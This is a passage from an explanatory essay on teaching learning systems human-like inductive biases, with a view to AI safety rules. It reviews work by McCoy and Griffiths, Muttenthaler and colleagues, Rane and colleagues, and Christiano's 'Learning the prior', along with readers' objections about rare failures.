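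The programs avoid this problem because no human descriptions went into them. They came from DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs and saves useful combinations of commands for later use. The agents that predicted these programs also came to favour the human boards, so human language wasn't necessary for this bias. People still shaped the training, since they had produced the boards and Kumar and colleagues had chosen the basic commands.

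### Practising on thousands of small languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started from a bias they could write down, a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior combines a few building blocks at random, such as "repeat this" and "either this or that", so languages with short definitions are more probable.

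They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used them to train an LSTM by meta-learning. For each language, they made a temporary copy of the network, trained the copy on between 10 and 200 strings, and tested it on other strings from that language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained from them would learn that language better.

A learner with a single adjustable number shows why this helps. Suppose the right value for each task is between 4 and 6, and one example moves the learner's number halfway to that value. After one example, a learner that starts at 0 is still off by 2 to 3, while one that starts at 5 is off by at most 0.5. Starting at 5 makes every task of this kind easier to learn, even though it doesn't give the learner the answer to any particular task.

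McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages it hadn't practised on. They compared it with a Bayesian learner from *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022), which searches explicitly for a rule that fits the strings. An LSTM that hadn't practised needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to do equally well. The practised network needed nearly as few examples as the Bayesian learner. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner sometimes took a week.

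The code that generated all the practice languages fits in a 21-kilobyte file, so a strong bias can come from very little human input if someone knows exactly what to include. The same data can also give a learner different biases depending on how it is trained. When McCoy and Griffiths trained a network to predict the next symbol across all 25,000 languages at once, as in ordinary pretraining, it did substantially worse.

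The benefit shrank when the task changed. After training on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children, the practised network had a perplexity of 19.67 and an ordinary one 19.75. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the next word, so lower is better. The gap was wider for a small network trained on only a thirty-second of the text, at 51.2 against 57.4. The practised network was also better at sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", whose structure resembles the repetition in the artificial languages. On a set of sensible sentences that tested other points of grammar, the two networks did almost equally well.

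This bias may also not be very human. McCoy and Griffiths chose the building blocks themselves and didn't measure them from people. They replaced Yang and Piantadosi's original set partly for a sensible engineering reason that has nothing to do with how people learn. About 94% of the languages the original set generated contained only one string, which made them useless for practice.

Using this method for safety would require a prior over rules about harm. Whoever writes that prior would need a set of building blocks that can express the correct rule briefly, but wouldn't need to know the rule itself. However, "with her consent" is harder to define in code than "repeat this".

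### Borrowing people's sense of similarity

Similarity judgments don't require anyone to define a concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues started with the 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about everyday objects described earlier. Those answers cover only a small range of pictures, so the researchers used them to adjust one "teacher" model and had it produce many more answers.

The teacher was SigLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. The researchers fitted a single linear transformation, which stretches some features and shrinks others, to its representations. They added a penalty for changing the existing similarities between representations. The teacher's agreement with people's odd-one-out choices rose from 44% to 62%, against a ceiling of about 67%. The researchers then used the adjusted representations to sort over a million photographs into 500 groups. They drew 10 million triplets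 from these groups, each with two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher assigned to each answer. They then fine-tuned other image models to give the same probabilities.

To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments of picture triplets from 473 people. Each triplet contained three quite different kinds of thing, three pictures from one category, or two pictures from one category and one from another. In an appendix, they report what happened when the teacher had not been adjusted to human judgments. The table gives the results for ViT-B, an ordinary image classifier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that can take pictures as input.

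| Agreement with the majority of people | Different kinds | Same category | Two and one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B before fine-tuning | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| ViT-B after learning from the unadjusted teacher | 56% | 57% | 92% |
| ViT-B after learning from the adjusted teacher | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

On the widest comparisons, such as a dog, a fish and a lorry, a fairly small image model trained specifically to judge similarity agreed with people more often than Gemini, which was trained on far more human text. With three items, guessing would score 33%. If developers know which human bias they want, teaching it directly may work better than hoping the model picks it up from general training.

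The second row complicates this, because much of ViT-B's improvement came from imitating a better teacher model, whether or not that teacher had been adjusted to human judgments. The judgments added about 12 points on different kinds of thing and 3 points within a category. Imitation also accounted for much of the gain in learning from one labelled picture per category, where the adjusted teacher had only a small but consistent advantage over the unadjusted one. Even the unadjusted teacher had learned from captions that people wrote, so neither version was free of human text.

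One of the other tests is closer to the question of how a learner extends a rule. In it, a model learns a category from some subtypes and is tested on others, such as learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then being tested on poodles. Fine-tuning on the teacher's judgments improved every model on these tests. A network that began with random weights and learned only from those judgments did almost as well as the pretrained ones. But when it had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 categories from one picture each, it was right about 27% of the time, compared with 56% for a pretrained model of the same size. It had learned from the judgments which things belong together in broad groups, but not enough of the detail that separates one member of a group from another.

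A learner of safety rules would need both to group a hidden brake fault with a lie and to distinguish a hidden fault from one the seller mentioned. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their models ignore context, which often decides judgments about harm.

### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give a reason to do this kind of work before any training on values. They argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a system that assumes the wrong concepts will draw the wrong conclusions about what they value. Suppose a visitor always walks round to the front of a house instead of using the side gate. An observer who assumes that she knows about the gate will conclude that she prefers the longer walk, but if she has never noticed the gate, her choice is not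 evidence of that preference. Rane and colleagues propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

This fits Wynn and colleagues' finding that learners with a more human sense of similarity learned human values better. The finding doesn't mean developers have to finish teaching concepts before they start teaching values. Some concepts, such as "cruel", are already partly evaluations, and people may only discover that they group cases differently when they disagree about a verdict.

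### Using human judgment as the prior

In *Learning the prior*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) proposed having people generalise from old cases to new ones instead of trying to copy human biases into a network. A network that learns from old cases and then judges new ones relies on a prior that nobody chose and that depends on details of the training method. In summarising Christiano's complaint, the Alignment Newsletter called this prior significantly worse than a human one.

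In his proposal, a person judges each case with the help of some background notes, Z. The person also says how plausible the notes are in themselves. A network, f, learns to predict the person's judgments, and a search looks for the notes that maximise

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

The sum is over the old cases, where x is a case and y is its known label. The formula is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, with a person supplying both the prior and the likelihood.

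For example, suppose one set of notes says to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm, and another says to refuse requests that contain alarming words. Both fit the old refusals equally well, so their sums are the same. If the person finds the first set 50 times as plausible, its total is higher by log 50, or about 3.9, so the search chooses it. A person then reads those notes and judges a sample of the new requests, including one about killing weeds, and the network learns from these judgments how to handle the rest.

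Christiano listed serious difficulties, and his post describes no experiment. The notes have to contain everything useful that an ordinary network would learn from the old cases, or developers will prefer the ordinary network. In the discussion below the post, he said the notes might have to be about as large as the network and look much like its weights. Nobody could read such notes unaided, so he hoped to use AI systems that help people judge long documents, for instance by debating what the documents imply. *notes on learning the prior*, a later exposition, treats the idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

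### The same gap one level up

A reader of Christiano's post asked whether his proposal only moves the problem, since the network that predicts people's judgments has a strange prior of its own and might not predict them correctly in new cases. Christiano answered that people can judge a random sample of the cases the network will face. The network then only has to predict judgments for more cases of the same kind, which networks do well.

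That answer works well for typical cases but is weak for rare ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, imagined a system that randomly gives a catastrophic answer with very low probability. If the rate is one in 10,000, the system has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 training questions without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in its next 10,000 answers. Christiano agreed that random samples guarantee only average quality. He also accepted that conditions change once a system is in use, so the "grue" problem remains.

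The objection applies more directly to the other methods. The 4.7 million odd-one-out answers cover less than half of one percent of the possible triplets of those 1,854 objects, and none of the triplets that include anything else. Many different ways of judging similarity fit all the answers. The one a model learns depends on the features it already had, and the teacher's features came from pretraining.

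Still, the gap may be smaller at this level, because many tasks bear on the same bias. Let θ be a bias and X₁ to Xₘ the examples from *m* different tasks. Then

P(θ | X₁, …, Xₘ) ∝ P(θ) · P(X₁ | θ) · … · P(Xₘ | θ)

If each task favours the human bias over a rival by only 2 to 1, twenty tasks favour it by about a million to 1. The learner's original preference, P(θ), then hardly matters unless it was extreme. But tasks on which the two biases agree leave the odds unchanged, as ambiguous examples do, so the tasks need to vary.

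Sharing one bias across many rules also spreads out the work of teaching it. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 examples to teach without the bias and 100 with it, a reduction of the size McCoy and Griffiths found for artificial languages. If teaching the bias takes 25,000 judgments, it will have saved more examples than that by the 28th rule. The judgments may also be easier to collect than the examples, since people can say which two of three cases are most alike without first agreeing on a policy.

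However, the bias's mistakes also affect every rule. A learner that groups hiding a brake fault with returning a lost wallet will misapply its rules about lying, fair dealing and dangerous products. Checking those rules against one another wouldn't reveal the error, because they would be consistent.

Researchers could measure how far a taught bias generalizes by leaving one subject out of the training. They could collect people's similarity judgments about borrowing, medical treatment and contracts, use them to adjust a model, and then teach it a rule about private messages from a few ambiguous examples. An unadjusted copy would learn from the same examples. If the adjusted model applied the rule to new messages more like people do than the copy did, the judgments would have taught it something about consent in general. McCoy and Griffiths' results with English suggest that the gain could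 be much smaller than on the subjects used to adjust the model.
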